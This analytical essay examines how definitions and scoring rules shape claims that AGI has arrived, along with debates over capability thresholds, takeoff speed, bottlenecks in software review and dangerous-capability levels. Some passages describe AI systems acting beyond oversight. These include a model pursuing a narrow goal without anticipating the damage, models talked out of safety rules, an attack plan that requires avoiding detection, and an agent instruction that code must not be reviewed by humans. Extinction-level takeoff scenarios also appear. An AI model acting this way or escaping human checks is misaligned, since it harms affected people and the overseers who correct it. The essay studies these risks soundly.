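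This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by price, but it does not rule out other loose standards, such as matching people on nine abilities out of ten. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets the strict standard. Something like this has already happened in programming. Copies of Claude did in 11 days what Sumner thought would take three engineers a year, even though a model with fixed weights cannot store what it learns.

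The combination argument therefore depends heavily on which standard is used. Its conclusion is nearly guaranteed under the strict standard for any machine with uneven abilities. Under a looser standard, the first human-level machine could be well below people at several things and would not have to be better than a person overall.

### Four ways to combine ten scores

Suppose a test scores ten abilities from 0 to 1, where 1 is the human standard. A machine scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.05 on the tenth. The following table shows the results of applying four common rules to this profile, before and after the weak score rises to 0.30.

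| Rule | Calculation | Result | Result if the weak score rises to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 0.9 + 0.05) / 10 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9⁹ × 0.05)^(1/10) | 0.674 | 0.806 |
| Harmonic mean | 10 / (9/0.9 + 1/0.05) | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies them, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The harmonic mean uses the reciprocal of each score. The reciprocal of 0.05 is 20, twice the sum of the other nine reciprocals, so the weak ability dominates the result. The minimum is the score of the weakest ability alone, and the strict standard uses this rule.

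The choice of rule can also change which of two machines ranks higher. A machine that scores 0.7 on all ten abilities gets 0.7 under every rule. The uneven machine scores higher than that under the arithmetic mean and lower under the other three rules.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how the work uses the abilities. If each job needs only one ability, the uneven machine does nine kinds of job better than the even one, and the arithmetic mean is a fair summary. But if every job has ten stages, each needing a different ability, and the scores are the chances of getting through each stage, the uneven machine finishes 1.9% of jobs and the even one 2.8%. The geometric mean is then the better guide, because it ranks the even machine higher.

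### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Their test, the best-known attempt to put a number on AGI, uses the arithmetic mean of scores on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. A full score of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
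| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The low scores for speed are surprising, since Kurzweil counted speed among the machine's clearest strengths. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full points for reading, writing and doing simple sums quickly. They earned nothing on the other seven speed tests, which include reacting to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. Most of these tests involve pictures, sound or movement, which GPT-4 could not handle and GPT-5 handled slowly.

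Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out of the definition because they wanted to measure mental abilities. The definition also sets a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything the test covers, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score less than 100, so a machine could match them without counting as AGI.

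Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. They have not scored newer models, so the 57 is out of date. A newer model with no storage and full marks on everything else would score 90, but they warned that such a system would still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

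### Stricter averages and unequal weights

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean can make a system look general even when it fails completely at something essential. He raises each score to a power p, takes the arithmetic mean of the results, and raises that mean to the power 1/p. This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. His final measure is the average over all values of p between −1 and 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 24.

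A single zero makes this measure zero whenever p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on which number he chose, and one a thousand times smaller would have given 8. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would add 3 points to its arithmetic mean but lift its geometric mean from 16 to about 55. The measure is therefore extremely sensitive to the difference between no ability and very little, which is hard to test accurately.

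Fourati argues that his measure fits other evidence better, because 24 is closer than the arithmetic mean to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But the two percentages measure different things, and the match has probably not lasted. The best models now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while under Fourati's formula a model that still scored zero for storage could get at most about 38, even with full marks on the other nine abilities.

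Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a zero for storage should count as worse than a zero for speed. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He suggests giving more weight to abilities more central to intelligence. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for storage and 6% for speed.

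These weights have the opposite effect from the one his example supports. They raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to 30, because storage now counts for less than the original 10%. Reynolds based the weights partly on how closely each ability correlates with the general factor in people, which doesn't measure whether a mind needs that ability. Nearly everyone can store new memories, so storage can be indispensable and still explain little about how people differ.

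No set of weights can fully solve this problem, since a weighted average still lets other scores make up for a zero. Reynolds's second proposal, to test systems more than once, is a better remedy. If a model scores 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, a single test is misleading. He would require evidence that a system's pattern of scores stays the same when conditions change, and that the system can remember without outside help what it was taught in earlier sessions.

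### Skilled workers and valuable work

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a framework first published in 2023, compares machines with people who have the skill in question. The reason, Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers choose specialists for most jobs rather than hiring at random. The median adult cannot translate Finnish at all, so a machine that beats the median adult at it may still be a poor translator.

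The framework treats breadth and depth as separate dimensions. To count as AGI, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging its own work. It is "competent AGI" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled people and "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th. A system that outperforms everyone is superintelligent. According to Todd, the 2025 update of the framework still put the best systems at "emerging AGI", the stage below competent.

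The newer DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues compares machines with ordinary adults instead. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that a system would need to match the median adult on all ten faculties to count as AGI. Ordinary adults are easier to match, but under this minimum rule a system fails if even one faculty falls short. A system could therefore pass one of DeepMind's standards and fail the other, depending on whether its main weakness was mediocre professional skill or a single very weak faculty.

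OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because of the word "most", a system could meet this definition and still fail at a large minority of jobs. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. It also does not exclude physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out.

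Kahn also describes a purely financial definition. According to a 2024 report by The Information, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The definition suits a contract because accountants can check it, but profits don't measure intelligence.

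### How the definition moves the date

By one definition, which does not require a machine to reach human level, AGI is already several years old. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality and level of intelligence independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, because models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

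In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and explore an old Atari game. To count as general, it must also assemble a model car with robotic hands and pass a longer, tougher conversation test. Both definitions apply the minimum rule, since a system must pass every part. The harder requirements, including the physical one, account for the difference of about four years between the forecasts.

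A much larger gap appears in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which it called full automation of labour. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites forecasts of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

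These dates are 69 years apart, although the two questions ask for nearly the same thing. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The gap is therefore poor evidence that full automation will take so much longer, and respondents probably had no single firm date in mind. Perhaps those who thought about a whole job remembered parts of it that they would not have listed as tasks, such as calming an angry customer. The survey also dates from 2023, before models could do long projects, so both dates may be much too late.

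### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later see that period, and possibly Astra itself, as the moment AGI was created. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

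Brockman did not define AGI precisely at the launch. According to a report in The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contracts. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Brockman had been clearer earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to still be jagged, but to have a floor that covered almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is close to the minimum rule, except that it leaves out physical work and "almost" allows a few failures.

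Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and gave no definition. He had made the same claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman's test was whether an AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Kahn notes Huang's qualification that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Huang also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. A single business success is a very narrow test, because a company can become valuable through luck or timing, and running one does not require every human ability.

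Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness with OpenAI's memory features, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize found that in that harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that this was effectively human parity on the benchmark.

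ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test this for only a small class of skills, so a good result leaves most others untested. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in its standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. According to TNW, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra would pass a broader test.

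The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objected that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang does have that incentive, but it does not show that his claim is false. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because nobody can check the claim without one.

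Marcus also has a more general objection to such announcements. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the announcements confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. On this view, a system should be judged on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, accuses Marcus of changing his standard. Marcus is a co-author of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in the September dispute he relied on ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. The charge is fair if Marcus uses the list to decide whether AGI has arrived, but he did not invent the list in response to Astra. He and Brundage agreed on it in *Where will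 AI be at the end of 2027?*, soon after Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, and said openly that some of the criteria concerned intelligence on a par with leading humans. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027.

The choices behind these positions are as follows.

| | Tasks | People | Cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, early 2026 | Intellectual work on a computer | Not stated | Not stated | Able to do almost every task |
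| Huang, March 2026 | Building a $1 billion company | Successful founders, by implication | Not stated | One success |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a person can learn | People in general | As little experience as a person needs | Every skill |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Ten listed tasks | Partly leading experts | Not stated | Eight out of ten |

Much of the dispute could therefore continue even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. In June, Aguilera Briones had examined a similar claim, that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on a psychological profile, on efficient learning, or on levels such as DeepMind's. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the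 scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results need independent checking. Astra's action counts on ARC-AGI-3 have since considerably strengthened the case for AGI under definitions based on efficient learning.

Money and supervision get little attention in these arguments, though they can change the verdict as much as the choice of tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in one independent set of tests. Astra also ranked well below its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The human cost is just as uncertain, because an employer would count wages while a biologist might count energy. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, but estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent.

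The machine's price also leaves out the time a person spends supervising it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he had to sit with it for three hours.

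## Whether one missing ability can act as a threshold

If GPT-5.6 had needed no supervision, Halperin could have given it a hundred chores like the playlist transfer and gone to bed. Improving only how long the model can work alone would have made its other abilities far more useful to him. In this sense, an ability has a threshold if a small gain at some level has a much larger effect than equal gains below that level.

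The combination argument relies on a threshold, because Kurzweil thought pattern recognition was the last major ability machines needed to reach human-level intelligence. Language models gained it and still lacked other abilities. One of those could still be the last one needed, and the obvious candidates are long-term storage and the judgement to notice that a project has gone wrong.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

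Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably".

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's, with some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but it has the same main parts and no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only people have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that gradual improvements to one kind of brain can make an enormous difference to what its owners achieve, and that the same could happen with AI.

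Some people compare the effect of one missing ability to nuclear fission. A chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.99, about 7 are left after 500 generations. If the factor is 1.01, there are about 145,000. Individual neutrons behave the same way above and below 1, and adding a little uranium moves the factor smoothly past that point.

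Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the human threshold was. It may have been communication, the abstract concepts that made communication worth having, or something nobody has thought of. It may also have been a mixture of abilities, each of which had to be good enough before they could work together. In that case, an AI that was worse than early humans at one thing, such as long-term memory, could become much more capable once developers fixed that weakness. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes an older statement of the view, which describes "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

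If there is a threshold, nobody has identified it, so nobody can say how near a system is to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think crossing it might take a network three or four times larger, or a new design and ten years of research. Their wider case requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, but a threshold would shorten the warning. For example, someone watching early humans who decided to pay attention once they were halfway to the moon would have waited millions of years and then had about two days before they arrived.

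The uncertainty is real, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a threshold that hasn't appeared could still lie a little further on. The supplement itself provides some evidence against a simple effect of size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, so networks grew about a thousandfold in four years. That is far more than the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. The later models were far more useful, but nobody can identify one size at which they crossed a threshold.

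### Whether evolution is a good guide to AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejected the comparison with apes because evolution selects for fitness, not intelligence, according to the summary in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*. A slightly cleverer chimpanzee doesn't necessarily have more offspring, so evolution could leave an easy improvement in reasoning unused for millions of years. AI companies want better reasoning and try to adopt each improvement as soon as it is available, so their progress should be smoother.

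AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar reply. Selection for the activities people excel at could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success, because language lets people pool what they know, and a person without anyone else's knowledge would not get to the moon.

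*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* bases its explanation of the human leap in ability on this point. Animals could pass on very little of what they learned, so each generation started almost from scratch. Culture removed that bottleneck, and human abilities then grew much faster than genes could change. Language models start with the written record of that culture, so they cannot make the same leap. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI.

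This explanation does not entirely remove the worry. A model with fixed weights loses what it learned when a session ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. Saved notes and the training of new models already carry some of that experience forward. If they carry only a small part of it, reliable long-term storage might do for AI agents some of what culture did for people.

Christiano's critics also question whether developers are so much better than evolution was at finding improvements. One participant in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests AI progress may come in jumps because people take a long time to notice simple, powerful changes. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are a small example, since the model already had the ability.

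AI Impacts looks for jumps in the history of technology and measures each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than about ten years in any technology, and found no convincing reason to expect another from AGI, though it considers the question open. It made this assessment before language models became widely useful. The rarity of large jumps is a good reason to doubt any particular prediction of one, but it is weak evidence about a technology that might take over its own development.

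### What a machine can do without the missing ability

A missing ability holds a machine back only if the task requires it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of positions, although he was almost certainly better at judging a position. In 2023 an American amateur won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, a threat most club players would have noticed. Beforehand, anyone would probably have said that championship Go required noticing such threats, but programs had been beating champions without that ability.

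People also have abilities that matter little outside human life, such as an exceptional skill at telling faces apart. A machine could be poor at these and still transform an industry or break into a bank's computers. Its weakness at one of them is reassuring only if the harm in question requires that ability.

Generality comes in degrees too. A model may be able to transfer what it knows to nearly any problem in software but to few problems in plumbing. Speeding up research, replacing office workers and seizing power require different sets of abilities, so machines could gain them years apart and in an unexpected order. Some important questions don't depend on ability. For example, most people think animals deserve some moral consideration without requiring that they can do algebra.

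On this view there are many thresholds, and matching people at everything is not a particularly important one. Whether any single threshold is sharp depends largely on whether people can use a machine before it can do the whole job. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to be adequate in every situation before anyone lets it drive alone. By then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars arrive. But AI Impacts adds that a new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. A carmaker can put the bicycle detector in ordinary cars years earlier, while people still drive them, so most of the safety gain would come gradually.

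### How long programs took to cross the human range

If human-level performance is a narrow band, a machine will pass through it quickly and people will have little time to react. Games provide the longest records. The dates below come from AI Impacts.

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
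| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |

The starting dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) relies on a diagram by Moravec that gives no source, and puts the end at 2006, when the best program's rating first exceeded the best human rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) had only informed guesses for the early programs. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) recounts that the program Chinook took the title after drawing six games with the champion, who then withdrew because he had cancer. The StarCraft program beat a strong professional, but *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) does not claim that it was better than everyone, and adds that the comparison depends on how fast the program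 may issue commands. These problems are too small to reduce a crossing time of decades to one of months.

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, reasoned from such records in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that a general system combines many skills, so if each skill crosses the human range slowly and at its own time, overall performance should not cross it much faster. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets her evidence against the view that the human range is tiny. Go programs took about twenty years to cross the whole human range, from losing to a child playing under a heavy handicap to beating everyone, but only six months to cross the top of it, from never having beaten a professional to dominating the world's best players.

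Grace gave reasons why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware improved chess programs by only 30 to 60 Elo points, while a very rough calculation from human brain sizes gave about 300 points for doubling the brain. The range from a beginner (800) to the highest human rating (2,882) is about 2,080 points. A chess program would need between 35 and 70 doublings to cover that range, while a machine that improved the way brains seem to would need only seven. The figure of 300 rests on weak correlations, so this difference is possible but not established.

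Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Grace's article, is that a grandmaster differs from a beginner mostly in having studied chess for years, so the gap between them reflects training as well as intelligence. The range of general ability among people with equal training could be much narrower than the chess ratings suggest.

Recent results fit this better than the games do. If human scores follow a normal curve, the z-scores that Morris and colleagues calculated for ARC-AGI-1 put Gemini 2.5 Pro at about the 15th percentile of people and Gemini 3 Pro, from the same year, at about the 68th. In the five years before 2025, language models scored almost entirely below the human range on that test. AI Impacts (2020) found a quick crossing in image classification, where programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The records from games are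 therefore good evidence against a general rule that machines cross the human range at once, but they give little reason to expect that the next ability will take decades.

### When a gradual gain has a sudden effect

Suppose a project succeeds only if ten abilities all work, and a machine has a 99% chance of success with each of nine and a 20% chance with the tenth. If the chances are independent, its chance of completing the project is 0.99⁹ × 0.2, or 18%. Raising the chance of success with the tenth ability to 90% brings this to 82%. A client who was right not to rely on the machine before might now give it most of the work.

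The other nine abilities have to be reliable first. If they were at 90% instead of 99%, the machine would complete 8% of projects before the improvement and only 35% after it. Years of work raising those nine to 99% would have increased the share of completed projects from 8% to 18%, which looks like slow progress. Most of the benefit of that work comes only when the tenth ability improves. This arithmetic underlies Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that several factors may each need to be good enough.

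Independence means that failing at one thing makes failing at another neither more nor less likely. Real failures often go together, because a machine that misreads its instructions will plan, calculate and check the wrong thing. The overlap hardly matters in this example, where success rises from 20% to 90% if the failures overlap as much as possible and from 11% to 81% if they never coincide. It matters more with ten abilities at 80% each, where independence gives a success rate of 11% but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. A forecast that multiplies many middling probabilities is therefore unreliable without evidence on how the failures are related.

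The calculation also assumes that the machine gets only one attempt. If it can test the result of the weak step and try up to five times, that step succeeds 67% of the time and the whole project 61%, without any improvement in the ability. The gain depends on having a reliable test and attempts that do not all fail for the same reason. Where such tests exist, as in formal proof, one weak ability is much less of a barrier.

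Multiplication alone does not produce a sharp threshold. Each gain of ten points in the tenth ability adds about nine points to the success rate, whether that ability is weak or already strong. The change is sudden if the ability itself improves quickly, or if people start relying on the machine only above some success rate, such as 80%.

The curve is sharper when a task uses the same ability many times. If a job has 20 steps and the machine gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes 12% of jobs without error. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a leap in finished work. Morris and colleagues mention a related dispute about language models. Some researchers reported abilities that emerged abruptly as models grew, and others replied that the scoring had created the effect by giving credit only for completely correct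 answers. The second group has a good point about measuring progress, but a user who needs all 20 steps to be right still gets a sudden improvement.

### Why a job stays slow when most of it is fast

Conversely, one slow part can hold back a machine that is extremely fast at everything else. Suppose AI makes a share p of a job 100 times faster, while the rest still takes a person as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/100) times faster.

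| Share made 100 times faster | Hours the job now takes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 5.95 | 17 times |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 | 100 times |

With 95% of the work automated, the person's five hours take up most of the remaining time. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only from 17 to 20, but automating the last 5% would raise it to 100. The part that was a bottleneck therefore becomes a threshold when a machine takes it over.

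This matters most for AI research, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect a feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs. If people still do a twentieth of the work, research might go 17 times faster, which would be extraordinary but not enough for AI progress to become uncontrollable in an afternoon. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything. Greater intelligence also does not automatically shorten an experiment that has to run for a month on a fixed number of chips.

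The formula assumes that the human share stays the same size. That share could shrink if people drop steps they no longer need, or grow if someone has to check everything the machine produces.

### Coding and finished software in 2026

Software is the best place to look for such bottlenecks, because developers record nearly every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the later activity of each developer who started using an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The following figures combine the effects of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

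| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase in code does not result in more software reaching users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

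Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra review, while a high elasticity would mean that more of one could make up for a lack of the other.

With this elasticity, if the amount of code rises by a factor A and the review effort stays fixed, output at the next stage rises by a factor of (θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3). Here θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. The limit disappears if AI takes over the review as well. The formula also implies that an improvement close to the release is worth more than an equal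 one at the start, because it passes through fewer stages.

The study is observational, since the developers chose when to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains, but easier coding could produce a similar pattern if developers started many experiments they never meant to release. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, the difference between 17.3 and 1.3 is so large that lines of code are clearly a bad measure of AI's contribution.

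He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a bottleneck of this kind at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's workload roughly doubled.

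The company changed how it reviewed code, and review did not stop it from reaching its target. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes written without AI.

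He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but that measure doesn't count faults nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what engineers could spend on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." An organisation can therefore get past a human bottleneck either by waiting until a machine does the slow part as well as a person, or by deciding that nobody has to do that part so carefully. Output rises suddenly in either case, but only the first requires the machine to gain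 an ability.

### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies already judge danger by particular abilities rather than by overall human level. They set separate thresholds for cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research, and require stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. Models cross these thresholds at different times. In September 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber security, the highest in its framework. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, has crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers help with new ones.

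Astra reached that level even though it scored well below full marks in ARC Prize's standard harness and did worse than its predecessor on a set of workplace tasks. This strongly supports the view that dangerous abilities can arrive without full generality, so a government would have been wrong to wait for agreement on whether Astra was AGI before acting.

Morris and colleagues propose tracking both a model's strongest abilities and its floor, the level it reaches across all abilities. Two models with the same average can be dangerous in different ways. One might be very persuasive but unreliable on facts, while another might be good at cyber attacks and easy to talk out of its safety rules. A third kind of model has great technical skill but little grasp of context, so it might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the damage. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after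 the clay servant of Jewish legend.

They also suggest that unevenness can make a system safer in one respect. A specialist that cannot carry out a plan across several fields needs people to fill the gaps, and those people may notice what it is doing. An evenly capable agent does not need their help. On this argument, improvement in a system's weakest abilities is a warning even when no single score is alarming, because it brings the system closer to acting alone. Unevenness might also affect how jobs change. Morris and colleagues expect uneven systems to work mostly alongside people, while evenly capable systems might change little until they become cheaper than workers and then replace them quickly.

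A missing ability protects mainly against a system acting on its own, and much less against misuse. A criminal who can plan and buy equipment but cannot write an exploit can get that skill from a specialised model. A gap in one model also gives little protection if a second model or a better harness can fill it. The safety of uneven systems also depends on people continuing to check them, and He and colleagues' company shows how readily an organisation reduces those checks when they become inconvenient.

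### Abilities that are dangerous only together

Morris and colleagues note that catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, because they combine reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. This is a problem for any scheme that tests abilities separately. Suppose an attack requires a model to have expert knowledge, solve technical problems, avoid detection and keep a plan going for months. The model has a 90% chance of meeting each of the first three requirements and a 10% chance of meeting the last. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds about 7% of the time.

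The developer then gives the model better long-term memory, and the last chance rises to 80%. The attack now succeeds 58% of the time, eight times as often as before. Tests of expert knowledge and the other two skills give the same results as they did before the change. The memory upgrade was an ordinary improvement that customers had been asking for, and long-term memory may have no danger threshold of its own.

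Some tests do combine skills. In a simulated attack on a computer network, for example, the model must explore, write programs and adjust its plan. Such tests are most informative when they include the tools and memory that users will have, and when developers repeat them after changing the harness as well as after training a new model. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly between harnesses.

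Cyber attacks are easier to test than biological attacks, because testers can build a copy of a network and let the model attack it. Nobody can safely rehearse a full biological attack, so testers have to divide it into harmless pieces, measure each piece, and estimate how likely a model would be to manage them all. That estimate depends on whether failures on different pieces tend to occur together, which separate tests cannot measure.
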